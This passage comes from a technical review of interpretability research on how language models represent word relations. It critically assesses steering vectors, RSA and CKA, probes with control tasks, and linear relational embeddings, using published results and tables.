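If a steering vector makes the model write about a concept, it presumably represents that concept well. Most of the temperature vectors did poorly on this test. A language model scored the steered texts from 0 to 2. Across layers, the average scores ranged from 0.19 to 0.50 for Celsius and from 0.12 to 0.34 for Fahrenheit, compared with 1.09 to 1.70 for the water words. The vector for 35 °C may therefore represent something other than the temperature, such as the digits in the number.

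Random errors in the vectors would usually lower the correlation, so they are unlikely to explain a score as high as 0.62. At each depth the researchers compared across the models, the temperature match also stayed significant when they removed the 20% of water words with the weakest vectors. Qwen's vectors were the worst at steering, yet its results were about as strong as OLMo's. How well vectors steer a model may be a poor guide to whether their arrangement is meaningful.

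The temperature test uses only 14 of the 131 Celsius temperature vectors the researchers made, because the 18 water words correspond to only 14 different temperatures.

The wording of the passages could also produce some of the match. Each water vector is an average over whole passages, and the sample passage about snow mentions winter and customers' coats. The vectors may therefore reflect the vocabulary of passages about cold and heat as well as the concepts themselves. In the earliest layer tested, where the model has done little processing, the correlation for Celsius was already 0.56, against a shuffled average of 0.34, which is consistent with an effect of vocabulary. Running the same test on word counts from the passages would show how much the vocabulary contributes.

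Cowley and colleagues also chose the pairings by hand, because testing every possible pairing would have taken more computation than they had available. Some choices are debatable, such as placing fog at 10 °C and pairing "stronghold" with "conviction". The permutation test shows that the chosen pairing does better than nearly all random ones, but not that it is the best. Eighteen words have more than six quadrillion possible orders, so even with a p-value of 0.0002, billions of pairings could match better.

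The study also does not show that a model uses the matching arrangements, as Cowley and colleagues acknowledge. They cite one case in which a model seems to use such a match. Gurnee and colleagues found in 2025 that attention heads line up two distant sets of representations before comparing them. It is still unknown whether anything similar happens with water and temperature.

### Hidden states and word associations

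RSA can also test how closely a model's hidden states match its own answers. In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) gave eight models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, two word-association tasks using 5,000 common nouns. In the forced-choice task, a model was given a noun and 16 candidates and picked the two most closely related to it. Each noun had 313 trials, which together paired it with every other noun once. In the free-association task, the model produced five words associated with a noun, and did this 126 times for each noun.

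The researchers treated two nouns as similar if they drew similar responses. They correlated these similarities with the cosines between each model's hidden states for the same nouns, and did the same for several other sources of similarity. The table gives the correlations (Pearson's r), averaged over all models, layers and methods of extracting hidden states.

| Source of the similarities | Correlation with hidden states |
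|---|---|
| Hidden states of the other seven models | 0.74 |
| Forced choice | 0.43 |
| fastText vectors | 0.20 |
| Free association | 0.18 |
| BERT vectors | 0.11 |

A model's hidden states thus matched those of other models better than they matched its own answers. The low figure for free association may be due more to the task than to the models. Responses could be any word, so even nouns with similar meanings often shared few responses.

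The forced-choice data also matched the hidden states better overall than on nearest neighbours. Only about 20% of a noun's five nearest neighbours in the hidden states were also among its five nearest in the forced-choice data. When the researchers predicted hidden-state similarities for new nouns, the other models and the fastText and BERT vectors accounted for 56.9% of the variance, and adding the two association tasks raised this only to 58.7%.

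The results also depended on how the hidden states were extracted. When a prompt asked for the meaning of each noun, the average correlation with forced choice was 0.43, and the best match came about 30% of the way through the layers. Averaging each noun's hidden states over 50 ordinary sentences lowered the correlation to 0.35 and moved the best match to about 72% of the way through. A researcher looking at a single layer could therefore reach a different conclusion depending on how the words were presented.

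Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, found more stability when they changed only the examples in a prompt. They gave Llama 3 70B example descriptions paired with the matching words, then a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and the model had to supply the word. They then computed a table of similarities between the model's representations of many everyday objects. The table from prompts with 120 examples had a correlation of 0.800 with the table from one example and 0.970 with the table from 24.

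Some of this agreement is expected, since every prompt had the same format. But it suggests that the arrangement of concepts depends little on which other concepts a prompt mentions. Models whose tables were closer to Llama's also did better on a range of language and reasoning tests (ρ = 0.831). But models with more parameters and training data also tended to have closer tables, so the shared arrangement may not be what improves performance.

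Both studies concern attributional similarity or association between single concepts. A table can show that doctor is close to patient without showing that doctors treat patients. Cowley and colleagues use difference vectors, which comes closer to comparing relations.

### RSA and centred kernel alignment

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is the best-known alternative to RSA. Kornblith and colleagues proposed it for comparing neural networks in 2019. In its usual linear form, the researcher subtracts each system's average vector from all of its vectors, then makes a table of the dot products between every two items, including each item with itself. If K and L are the two tables, the score is

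CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

CKA is the cosine of the two tables, with each treated as a long list of numbers. It is 1 when the tables are identical or differ only by a constant factor. Rotating all of a system's vectors leaves their dot products unchanged, so the water words and temperatures in the earlier example would have a CKA of 1 as well as an RSA correlation of 1.

RSA and CKA differ when the vectors change in length. If the vector for 100 °C were twice as long, none of the cosines would change and the RSA correlation would still be 1, but CKA would fall to 0.95. Cowley and colleagues rejected CKA because it depends on the sizes of the similarities, not just their order. The drawback of ranks is that a large difference between two similarities counts no more than a tiny one if the order is the same.

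In *ReSi*, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2025) tested how reliable such measures are. Their benchmark covers 24 measures and 14 types of neural network that process text, images or graphs. A good measure should, for example, give lower similarity to two networks that make different predictions, or to two layers that are further apart. Other tests check whether a measure can separate groups of networks that were trained differently, such as on correct or random labels, or with or without a shortcut (an added feature that gives away the answer).

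The table shows RSA and CKA results for BERT trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Higher is better, and 1 is a perfect score. The first two rows and the last row are rank correlations, and the other rows measure how well the groups can be separated.

| What the measure should detect | RSA | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Differences in overall accuracy | −0.23 | −0.06 |
| Differences in individual predictions | 0.44 | 0.48 |
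| Training on correct or random labels | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| Reliance on shortcuts | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Training on altered text | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Distance between layers | 0.96 | 0.96 |

CKA and RSA both track the distance between layers very well, but neither predicts accuracy well. None of the 24 measures did best throughout. CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs, and RSA did not stand out overall. Two of the measures gave substantially different results even though they differed only in how they prepared the vectors.

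For language models, Klabunde and colleagues recommend CKA or a related measure, distance correlation. That advice may not apply to Cowley and colleagues' problem of matching water words to temperatures, which involves comparing different concepts within one layer. The benchmark compares how different networks or layers represent the same inputs.

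## Classifiers trained to read relations from hidden states

RSA and plain cosine similarity use every entry of a hidden state, including many that may have nothing to do with relations. A probe learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each entry, so it can ignore the irrelevant ones.

### Training and scoring a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's hidden states distinguish opposites from synonyms. The researcher runs the model on sentences that contain word pairs of both kinds, saves one layer's hidden state for each sentence, and labels it. The simplest probe multiplies the hidden state h by a matrix W, adds a constant vector b, and uses softmax to turn the result into a probability for each label:

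probabilities = softmax(Wh + b)

Training adjusts W and b to make the correct labels more probable, while the language model's own parameters stay fixed. The probe's score is its accuracy on pairs outside its training data. Its accuracy on the training pairs would mean little, because if each hidden state has 4,096 numbers, a linear probe can almost always fit any two-way labelling of 4,000 examples, even a random one.

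A high score on new pairs can still have several explanations. The probe may have learned the task from its training examples and used the hidden states only to identify the words. It may respond to properties of single words instead of the relation between them. It may also detect relational information that the model never uses.

### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much of a probe's success could come from memorising words. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, from 45 possible tags, using hidden states from ELMo, an early language model. For a control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. Grammar doesn't help predict random tags, so the probe has to recognise each word and remember its tag. They defined selectivity as the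 accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The largest probe was only 0.1 points better than the linear one on the real tags but far better at memorising, which is a reason to prefer linear probes. Linear probes can miss information that a model stores in a non-linear form, so researchers can also train a more complex probe to check for it. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), a probe with a hidden layer generally did no better where a linear probe had found little.

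Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe relies more on word identity in the first layer because words are easier to identify there.

The control measures only one shortcut, so high selectivity is weaker evidence that the hidden states encode the property than the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) suggests. Low selectivity is also hard to interpret. A probe can learn a random tag for each word only if the hidden states identify the word, so the control score depends on the states as well as on the probe. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works through prompts scored 74.5% on random tags, which made it look the least selective, although the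 paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. Labels that the probe has to memorise take more bits, so the measure reflects how difficult the labels are to learn from the hidden states.

A control works best when it preserves the shortcut a probe is most likely to use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would be effective when copied into another run. A state's effectiveness depended partly on its position in the reasoning, so the control shuffled labels only among states from the same position. The real probes still beat this control by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26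 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Keeping test words out of training

In studies of relations, a probe's most likely shortcut is to rely on a single word. Suppose the training data contain dog:animal, cat:animal and horse:animal, all labelled "is a kind of". A probe can learn to give that label whenever the second word is "animal", and will then label cow:animal correctly without any information about how cows relate to animals.

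Diera and Scherp prevent this by keeping the test words out of the training pairs. Giving each word a random label is then no longer a useful control, because a probe can't memorise labels for words that aren't in its training data and will score at chance.

A probe tested on new words can still use a shortcut. It may have learned to answer "is a kind of" whenever the second word is a broad term like "animal", and "furniture" and "vehicle" are also broad. Such a probe would label chair:furniture correctly but give dog:furniture the same label. Including mismatched pairs like dog:furniture in the test would expose this.

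### Information that a model does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether probes can find information that is useless for a model's task. They trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help the networks answer. They trained a probe to tell past from present using the networks' sentence vectors. The probe's training and test data contained different verbs.

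For one type of network, the probe was right 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% when the network's training data had included both tenses. Chance was 50%. Much of the information came from the GloVe vectors that the networks started with. When the networks started with random word vectors instead, the two figures fell to 63% and 64%.

In an artificial version of the task, the networks compared the first letters of two strings, and the researchers inserted the letter c into half of the strings at random. A probe could still detect the c well above chance. The probe did worse when the networks had smaller vectors, which suggests that networks keep irrelevant information when they have room for it. The hidden states of current language models have thousands of entries, so they have plenty of room for such information.

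Unlike these networks, language models can probably use relations between words to predict some of the text they were trained on, though they may not use this information to answer a particular question. Ravichander and colleagues argue that a probe's failure can be more informative than its success.

### Synonyms, opposites and categories

Diera and Scherp trained linear probes on three models of very different sizes. They took 1,000 word pairs for each of four relations from WordNet, a database of English words and the links between them, and added 1,000 unrelated pairs. They put each pair in three neutral sentences, such as "Consider A and B together", and averaged the hidden states over all the tokens in each sentence.

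The table gives the percentage of test pairs that the probe classified correctly at the best layer, with the average over all layers in brackets. Chance is 20%.

| Relation | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 (124M) | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonymy (happy:sad) | 68 (65) | 73 (68) | 98 (91) |
| Hyponymy (dog:beagle) | 58 (55) | 64 (59) | 84 (80) |
| Hypernymy (dog:animal) | 54 (50) | 56 (52) | 75 (66) |
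| Synonymy (happy:joyful) | 49 (46) | 54 (50) | 74 (72) |
| None (dog:table) | 55 (49) | 68 (62) | 93 (86) |

Accuracy rose with model size for every relation. Opposites were the easiest relation in all three models. Diera and Scherp describe synonymy as the hardest, but hypernymy was harder on average across Llama's layers. They found no particular "relation layer". Accuracy varied little with depth, and the position of the best layer was very uncertain.

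The probe may score highly on opposites partly by recognising features of the individual words. Many English opposites share a stem, such as "able" and "unable", and a probe could learn to recognise the prefix. WordNet also doesn't arrange adjectives into broader and narrower terms, so a probe that recognised adjectives could rule out both hypernymy and hyponymy. Both shortcuts could work on words the probe hadn't seen in training.

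The researchers also tested whether the probes were sensitive to word order. Reversing dog:animal to animal:dog changes the correct answer from hypernymy to hyponymy. In a test with only these two relations and unrelated pairs, accuracy for Llama fell from 88% to 81% when they reversed the hypernym pairs and from 89% to 65% when they reversed the hyponym pairs. Diera and Scherp conclude that models represent the direction of these relations in a biased way. But the figures show that direction is present. A probe that ignored order would give the same answer both times and could be right only once, so its two accuracies could not add up to more than 100%. Llama's add up to 169% for the hypernym pairs and 154% for the hyponym pairs. However, a probe that only checked which position held the broader word could also exceed 100%.

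The probes depended partly on the wording. With a new sentence, "A occurs with B", the average accuracy over Llama's layers fell from 72% to 47%, and with the words alone it fell to 55%. The best layer still reached 92% with the new sentence and 74% with the words alone. Diera and Scherp take this as evidence that the information hardly depends on the prompt, but many probes had evidently learned something specific to the training sentences.

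Their interventions used a sparse autoencoder to find the features with the largest weights in the probe. Adding 256 of these features to Llama's hidden states for unrelated pairs made the probe switch to the chosen relation in a net 66% to 79% of cases. Adding random features had less than a tenth of the effect, which is unsurprising because the researchers had picked the original features for their influence on the probe.

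### Hierarchies of places, people and animals

Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, compared what they could decode with what affected the model's predictions. They studied hierarchies such as Osaka, Japan, Eastern Asia and Asia, in which each item belongs to the next. For each parent, such as Japan, they computed a vector from a linear approximation of the model's step from child to parent. To classify Osaka, they chose the parent whose vector had the largest dot product with Osaka's hidden state. They tested on branches they had not used to fit the approximation. For places, they fitted it on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on Asia and Africa.

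They also edited the hidden states. For "Paris is part of", for example, they subtracted the vector for France, added the vector for Germany, and checked whether the model then gave Germany a higher probability than France. The table below shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, in per cent. The middle column shows a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, which had an advantage because its training data included some of the test items.

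| Domain | Correct parent | Correct parent, standard classifier | Successful edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 68 | 55 | 67 |
| Research topics | 52 | 36 | 35 |
| Persons | 89 | 63 | 65 |
| Organisations | 93 | 72 | 57 |
| Organisms | 72 | 55 | 57 |

The researchers used only items that the model had placed correctly in a multiple-choice test, so these figures do not measure how much knowledge the model contains.

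Edits sometimes failed even where decoding was accurate. When the researchers fitted the approximation on one domain and tested it on another, accuracy often remained fairly high, but edits succeeded much less often, and for some combinations almost never. The gap between accuracy and editing success also varied by model. For organisms, Llama 3.2 3B reached 90% accuracy and 65% successful edits, while Qwen3 14B reached 80% and only 12% on the same items. Someone looking only at accuracy would have concluded that both models represent these hierarchies in much the same way. Sakata and colleagues suggest that the representations behind Qwen3 14B's predictions may not be linear.

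Both measures were highest when the researchers restricted the approximation to about 150 to 250 of the 3,000 to 5,000 dimensions in each hidden state. These dimensions were largely different for each domain, but the vectors seemed to be arranged similarly, much as Cowley and colleagues found for water words and temperatures. The researchers compared the overall shapes of the sets of vectors using persistent homology, which tracks how clusters and loops form as one joins points that are further and further apart. They could not use RSA, because a place has no counterpart among the organisms. The average distance between the shapes was 1.88 for two hierarchies and 4.87 for a hierarchy and a set of ordinary nouns. But the vectors for the nouns came straight from the hidden states, while those for the hierarchies had gone through the fitted approximation, so some of the similarity could come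 from the processing.

### Noun compounds

A gas lamp uses gas, but a cabin lamp is in a cabin. English doesn't mark this difference, so a model has to infer the relation from the two nouns. Kendrick, Ormerod and colleagues (2025) looked for this relation with both RSA and a probe in *Investigating noun-noun compound relation representations in autoregressive large language models*.

For RSA, the researchers used 300 compounds in groups of five. One group contains gas lamp, two compounds with the same relation (battery lamp and gas car) and two with a different relation (cabin lamp and gas hose). All four share one word with gas lamp, so shared words alone can't distinguish the compounds that have the same relation from those that don't. They correlated the cosines between hidden states with a table of which compounds had the same relation. The highest correlation was 0.21, in the middle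 layers of LLaMA-3.2-3B, at the word after the compound (such as "and" in "It is a mountain stream and"). The highest correlations for GPT-2, Phi-1 and a small DeepSeek model were between 0.16 and 0.18.

LLaMA's correlation had already reached 0.09 at the first noun, before the model had read the second, so that much must come from the first noun alone. Gas and battery, for example, are both sources of energy and are more like each other than either is like a cabin. The groups therefore control for shared words but not for similar ones.

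The probe used 60 other compounds. In an earlier study, 34 people had judged which of 18 relations suited each compound, which gave 18 numbers per compound. Kendrick and colleagues trained a linear regression to predict these numbers from the hidden states of 58 compounds, then tested it on the other two. The test succeeded if matching the two predictions to the correct compounds gave a smaller total error than swapping them, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. They repeated the training and testing for all 1,770 possible pairs.

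They also ran each noun in a sentence of its own and averaged the two hidden states, so that the model never processed the compound. The probe did better when the nouns appeared together for GPT-2 and DeepSeek, but it made little difference for Phi-1 and LLaMA. The researchers suggest that Phi-1 and LLaMA already associate the individual nouns with particular relations. A simpler possibility is that the probe itself learned which nouns go with which relations. Either way, the probe's success with LLaMA is poor evidence that the model works out the relation when it processes the compound. The RSA results are better evidence for that, because LLaMA's correlations were significantly higher in almost every layer when the nouns appeared together.

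### BERT before and after fine-tuning

Gawin (2025), in *Relational Schemata in BERT Are Inducible, Not Emergent*, also combined a probe with RSA, and the two gave very different results. He took 3,600 pairs from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge, in three equal classes: taxonomic (such as "is a"), part-whole, and functional (such as "used for"). He used BERT's hidden state at a special token that precedes the text. A linear probe identified the class of 79% of new pairs, where chance is 33%. But the distances between hidden states barely correlated with whether two pairs belonged to the same class (ρ = 0.04). After he fine-tuned BERT on the class labels, the probe's accuracy rose to 90% and ρ to 0.77.

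Gawin concludes that BERT's original training gives it relational information but does not organise concepts by relation. A probe can detect relations that cosines miss. Suppose, for example, that a vector's first entry represents the topic (5 for temperature, −5 for size) and its second represents the relation (1 for opposites, −1 for similar meanings).

| Word pair | Vector | Cosine with hot:cold |
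|---|---|---|
| hot:cold | (5, 1) | 1 |
| hot:warm | (5, −1) | 0.92 |
| big:small | (−5, 1) | −0.92 |
| big:large | (−5, −1) | −1 |

A probe that uses only the second entry classifies all four pairs correctly. The cosines depend almost entirely on the topic, even though the relation has its own entry. A ρ of 0.04 therefore shows that relation classes account for little of the overall similarity between BERT's hidden states, but BERT may still have an organised representation of relations. Similarly, Diera and Scherp found that cosines did not separate synonyms from opposites in the layers where their probes did.

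The three classes are also very broad. The taxonomic class includes both "is a" and "distinct from", and there is little reason to expect cat:animal and cat:dog to have similar vectors. The rise to 0.77 is unsurprising after training BERT to separate these same classes, since RelBERT's training also changed which pairs had similar vectors.

Gawin's control does not rule out that the probe relied on single words instead of the relation between them. He shuffled the labels among the pairs, and accuracy fell to about a third. Any probe will do that badly when the test labels are random, whether it relies on relations or on words. His test pairs were new, but their words could also occur in training pairs. He could have tested for reliance on single words by giving each first word a random class, as Hewitt and Liang did, or by keeping the test words out of training.

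### Fitting degrees of similarity

Apart from the regression on noun compounds, these probes predict categories. In *Translation from the Information Bottleneck Perspective*, Taroni, Moncla and Laforest (2026) fitted a probe to human judgements of how similar spatial relations are. They took 30 sentences with spatial prepositions from the French original of Jules Verne's *Around the World in Eighty Days*. Thirty-five of their colleagues sorted the sentences into piles, grouping those with similar spatial relations. They measured the similarity of two sentences as the proportion of colleagues who put them in the same pile.

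For each preposition, the researchers took a vector F of 4,096 numbers from XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa. The cosines between these vectors had a Spearman correlation of only 0.079 with the human similarities. The researchers then fitted a matrix P that reduces each vector to a few numbers, and predicted the similarity of two sentences from the dot product of the results:

predicted similarity = (PFᵢ) · (PFⱼ)

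The correlation on held-out data was 0.26 with one number per sentence, 0.78 with five, between 0.75 and 0.76 with 10 to 20, and 0.58 with 100. A ridge regression, which penalises large weights, reached 0.65. With five numbers, the score varied by about 0.06 between test sets, so the results don't show that five is better than 10 or 20.

The contrast between 0.079 and 0.78 is probably exaggerated. Taroni and colleagues chose the sentences by grouping the vectors into 30 clusters, so the sentences were likely to be far apart in the model's space. This leaves less variation in the cosines to match human judgements.

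Thirty sentences give 435 pairwise similarities, while a matrix that reduces 4,096 numbers to five has 20,480 adjustable values. Such a matrix can almost always map 30 vectors to any 30 points in five dimensions. A penalty on large values limits this freedom, but only results on held-out data count as evidence.

The researchers used six-fold cross-validation, holding out each sixth of the data in turn. The main text doesn't specify whether they held out sentences or individual similarities. If they held out similarities, each sentence would still have had about 24 of its 29 comparisons in the training data. The fitting procedure could have used those to find the sentence's position relative to the others, then predicted the rest from that position. Replacing the hidden states with random vectors would be a useful control, because these might do nearly as well on such a test. If the researchers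 held out whole sentences, 0.78 would be much stronger evidence that the hidden states contain the information, because the projection would have worked for sentences it was not fitted to. Their analysis depends on this kind of generalisation because they use the projection to estimate similarities for hundreds of other sentences in the novel.

Shared prepositions may also have influenced the participants and the model. Two of the sentences describe going or carrying someone down "dans" (into) a cabin, and several others contain "dans". Taroni and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have grouped sentences because they shared a preposition. XLM-RoBERTa's vectors almost certainly encode the preposition, so a projection could match many of the participants' piles from that word alone. A baseline that used only the preposition would show how much of the 0.78 this explains.

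A fitted projection tests whether one can reconstruct human similarities from the hidden states. Even if it worked on new sentences, it would not show that the model's own similarities match people's, because human judgements determined which directions to keep. The cosines test that match directly, and here they did not agree with human similarities.

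## Linear maps from a subject to its related object

A linear relational embedding (LRE) is a matrix and a constant vector that together approximate how a language model gets from a subject, such as Miles Davis, to the object of one relation, such as the trumpet for "plays the instrument". Researchers calculate it from the model itself, whereas a probe learns from labelled examples. Alberto Paccanaro and Geoffrey Hinton proposed matrices for relations around 2000, long before transformers. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) showed that such a map can approximate much of a transformer's computation for at least some relations. Sakata and colleagues started from such maps to make their vectors for places and organisms.

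### Approximating the model's own computation

Let s be the subject's hidden state at a middle layer, at the last token of the name. Let o be the final hidden state at the end of the prompt, from which the model predicts the next token. If the rest of the prompt stays the same, o depends only on s, so we can write o = F(s). F covers many layers and is far from linear, but near any one subject s₀ a linear approximation is possible:

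F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + J(s − s₀)

J is the Jacobian, a table of slopes. Each entry gives how fast one number in o changes as one number in s changes. Software can calculate these slopes from the model's parameters, so the method involves no training. Hernandez and colleagues did this for eight subjects of a relation and averaged the results:

LRE(s) = βWs + b

Here W is the average of the eight Jacobians Jᵢ, and b is the average of F(sᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ. The scaling factor β is a single number, usually above 1, that makes the slopes steeper.

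A two-dimensional example shows why the map needs β. Suppose the two numbers in o are the logits for "Paris" and "Tokyo", and the researcher calculates the map using France and Japan as examples. Near both countries, each number in o rises by only 0.3 when the matching number in s rises by 1. The two hidden states average (0, 0), so b is the average output, (3, 2).

| Subject | Hidden state | Model's output | Map with β = 1 | Map with β = 2.25 |
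|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | (1, −1) | (4, 1) | (3.3, 1.7) | (3.68, 1.33) |
| Japan | (−1, 1) | (2, 3) | (2.7, 2.3) | (2.33, 2.68) |

The unscaled map gives "Paris" for both countries. The constant puts Paris ahead of Tokyo by 1, and Japan's hidden state reduces that lead by only 0.6. With β = 2.25 the reduction is 1.35, which is enough to change the answer to Tokyo. The local slopes are too small because the model's output is nearly flat around each country and changes steeply somewhere between them.

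The same thing happens in real models. For four relations, Hernandez and colleagues found that the true change in output between two subjects was 2.5 to 4.3 times as large as the change given by the slopes in W. They point to layer normalisation, which rescales vectors inside the model, so a change in the length of s doesn't produce a matching change in o. For GPT-J, an open model from 2021 with 6 billion parameters, they set β to 2.25 for every relation.

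### Results for 47 relations

Hernandez and colleagues measured an LRE's faithfulness, the share of new subjects for which it gives the same top answer as the model. They compared only the first token of each answer and tested only subjects for which the model had answered correctly.

With β at zero, the map gives the same answer for every subject, but its faithfulness in GPT-J still averaged 17% because some relations have few possible answers. Average faithfulness was 43% with β at 1, which leaves the map unscaled, 59% at 2.25 and 52% at 5. The unscaled map's answers therefore varied much too little between subjects, though more than those of the map in the example.

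They also measured causality by inverting the map. To change the model's answer for Miles Davis from "trumpet" to "guitar", they used the inverse of W to calculate the change in s that would turn the output for "trumpet" into the output for "guitar". They added that change to the hidden state and counted a success if the model's top answer became "guitar".

Of the 47 relations, 26 were factual, 8 were common knowledge, 6 were linguistic and 7 were stereotypes, such as the gender associated with an occupation. Almost half of the 47 had a faithfulness above 60% in GPT-J. The table shows some of them.

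| Relation | Different answers in the data | Faithfulness (%) | Causality (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective to comparative | 57 | 98 | 94 |
| Occupation to gender | 2 | 98 | 100 |
| Verb to past tense | 76 | 95 | 97 |
| Country to capital | 24 | 88 | 99 |
| Adjective to opposite | 95 | 69 | 86 |
| Musician to instrument | 6 | 59 | 76 |
| Company to headquarters | 163 | 21 | 49 |
| Person to father | 968 | 7 | 28 |
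| Company to chief executive | 287 | 6 | 31 |

GPT-J could name the chief executives of 69 companies, but none of the linear methods the researchers tried matched its answers more than 6% of the time. They concluded that the model finds some answers through a more complicated, non-linear process.

Simpler maps did worse on every type of relation. One added the same vector to every subject, which is the parallelogram model applied to hidden states. Another was a linear regression trained on the same eight examples. Faithfulness scores in GPT-2-XL and LLaMA-13B followed much the same pattern as GPT-J's, with rank correlations of 0.85 and 0.71. All three models are now old, but later studies still use the dataset and the method.

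### How a subject gathers facts

In the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", the words that name the relation come after the subject, so they cannot affect the hidden state at "Davis". A map from that state to "trumpet" can work only if the state already contains information about trumpets.

Hernandez and colleagues and *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) both summarise earlier studies of factual recall, which describe three stages. First, feed-forward blocks in the early and middle layers add facts to the state at the subject's last token, such as the instrument Davis played and the town where he was born. What they add depends largely on the name and little on the text before it. Second, information about the relation moves to the end of the prompt. Third, attention heads copy the requested fact from the subject's state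 to that position.

The LRE results fit this account. When Hernandez and colleagues applied the method to the subject's vector before the first layer, faithfulness was low, so the map depends on information that the layers add to that vector. Their prompts usually began with other examples of the relation, which could have indicated in advance which fact was needed. But the maps worked about as well on hidden states from prompts that contained only the subject's name.

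A subject's state can contain a fact that the model doesn't use. In one test, each of 11,891 prompts stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then began the sentence a third time. GPT-J ranked the true answer first in 2% of cases, while the relation's map, applied to the subject's state at its last mention, ranked it first in 54%.

These facts are easiest to read from the model's middle layers. For "plays the sport of", the map worked from about layer 7 to layer 17 of GPT-J's 28 layers, and faithfulness fell steeply after that. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the later layers remove such facts to make room for predicting the next word. When they left out the relation's wording, so that each athlete's name came directly before the sport, faithfulness kept improving in the later layers.

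### One relation's map on another's subjects

If an LRE represents its relation, it should fail on subjects of an unrelated relation and do better on those of a similar one. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) tested every relation's map on the subjects of every other relation. For example, they applied the map for an occupation's gender to the subjects of "characteristic gender" and counted the correct answers. The resulting table, with a row for each map and a column for each set of subjects, gives a graded measure of how similar any two relations are in the model.

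They use "faithfulness" to mean agreement with the true answer instead of the model's own answer, so their scores are lower wherever the model is wrong. In Hernandez and colleagues' tests, GPT-J gave the correct inside colour for only about 10 of 36 fruits.

Most maps did best on their own relation, but several did well on others, in a few cases with scores above 0.7. The three maps for the gender associated with an occupation, a characteristic or a university degree were nearly interchangeable, with scores around 0.65. The occupation map did better on characteristics than the characteristics map did. The maps for the inside and outside colours of fruit scored only about 0.3 on their own relations and about the same on each other's.

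Christ and colleagues then assembled a larger set of 79 relations, many of which they wrote to share a property. Relations whose answers are countries formed a block of high scores, and so did relations between opposites, both nouns and adjectives. Another block contained relations whose answer is already in the subject's name, such as a theorem and the mathematician it is named after. Contrary to their expectations, the gender relations split into one group for roles and one for people's names, and the age relations had nothing in common. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-NeoX-20B also showed blocks.

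They concluded that an LRE extracts a broad property, such as "country of X", rather than the specific relation. The blocks support this, but a high score can have other causes. If the only answers are "man" and "woman", a map that always gave the more common one would be right at least half the time, so 0.65 is a modest score. The map for a word's first letter worked on superlatives, probably because "strong" and "strongest" can begin with the same token.

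The table also provides little evidence about relations that differ only in detail, because most subjects have just one obvious country. A map that found the country most strongly associated with each subject would correctly identify both where a landmark is and where a dish comes from. People who were born in one country and made their careers in another would be a harder test, since "born in" and "worked in" would have different answers for the same person.

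This table compares whole relations more directly than averaging similarities between word pairs does. It also allows the asymmetry that Chen and colleagues found in human ratings, because map A's score on B's subjects can differ from map B's score on A's. But Christ and colleagues did not compare the scores with human judgements, so the table shows degrees of similarity in a model, but not whether people would agree with them.

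### Compressing the maps

If relations share properties, their maps should contain much the same information. Each of GPT-J's maps has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, so the maps for all 47 relations have about 788 million. Christ and colleagues replaced them with a single tensor network, a set of small tables of numbers multiplied together. The network reduces the subject, relation and object vectors to fewer dimensions and combines them through a three-way table. With 50 dimensions for the subject, 30 for the relation and 50 for the object, it has about 607,000 parameters.

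Networks with fewer than a million parameters scored well above the original maps, which averaged 0.41. However, the researchers trained these networks from scratch on the true answers rather than compressing the original maps, while the original method uses eight examples per relation and no training. For subjects outside the training data, the networks averaged 0.42 on the larger set of relations, compared with 0.30 for always giving a relation's most common answer. The high scores therefore depend a good deal on memorised answers and are weak evidence about how the language model stores relations.

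The edits by Hernandez and colleagues are better evidence that the original maps contain little information. When they inverted W to change an answer, they got the best results by keeping only 17 to 243 of its 4,096 directions, depending on the relation.

A network that has found the structure shared by all relations should also produce maps for new ones. On ordinary relations, the network tested succeeded only when the training data contained a relation so similar that the two maps were interchangeable. It did much better on arithmetic. After training on relations such as "number plus 6" and "number minus 3", it averaged 0.96 on arithmetic relations it had not seen, such as adding a different number. Presumably arithmetic relations vary in a regular way that ordinary ones do not.

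### Predicting faithfulness without the relation

Rohweder and colleagues argue that linearity depends mostly on the subject's hidden state, although the results for the 47 relations suggest that some relations are more linear than others. They tested this on OLMo-3-7B, an open model with published training data, where an LRE had a faithfulness of 87.5% for capitals and 7.5% for fathers.

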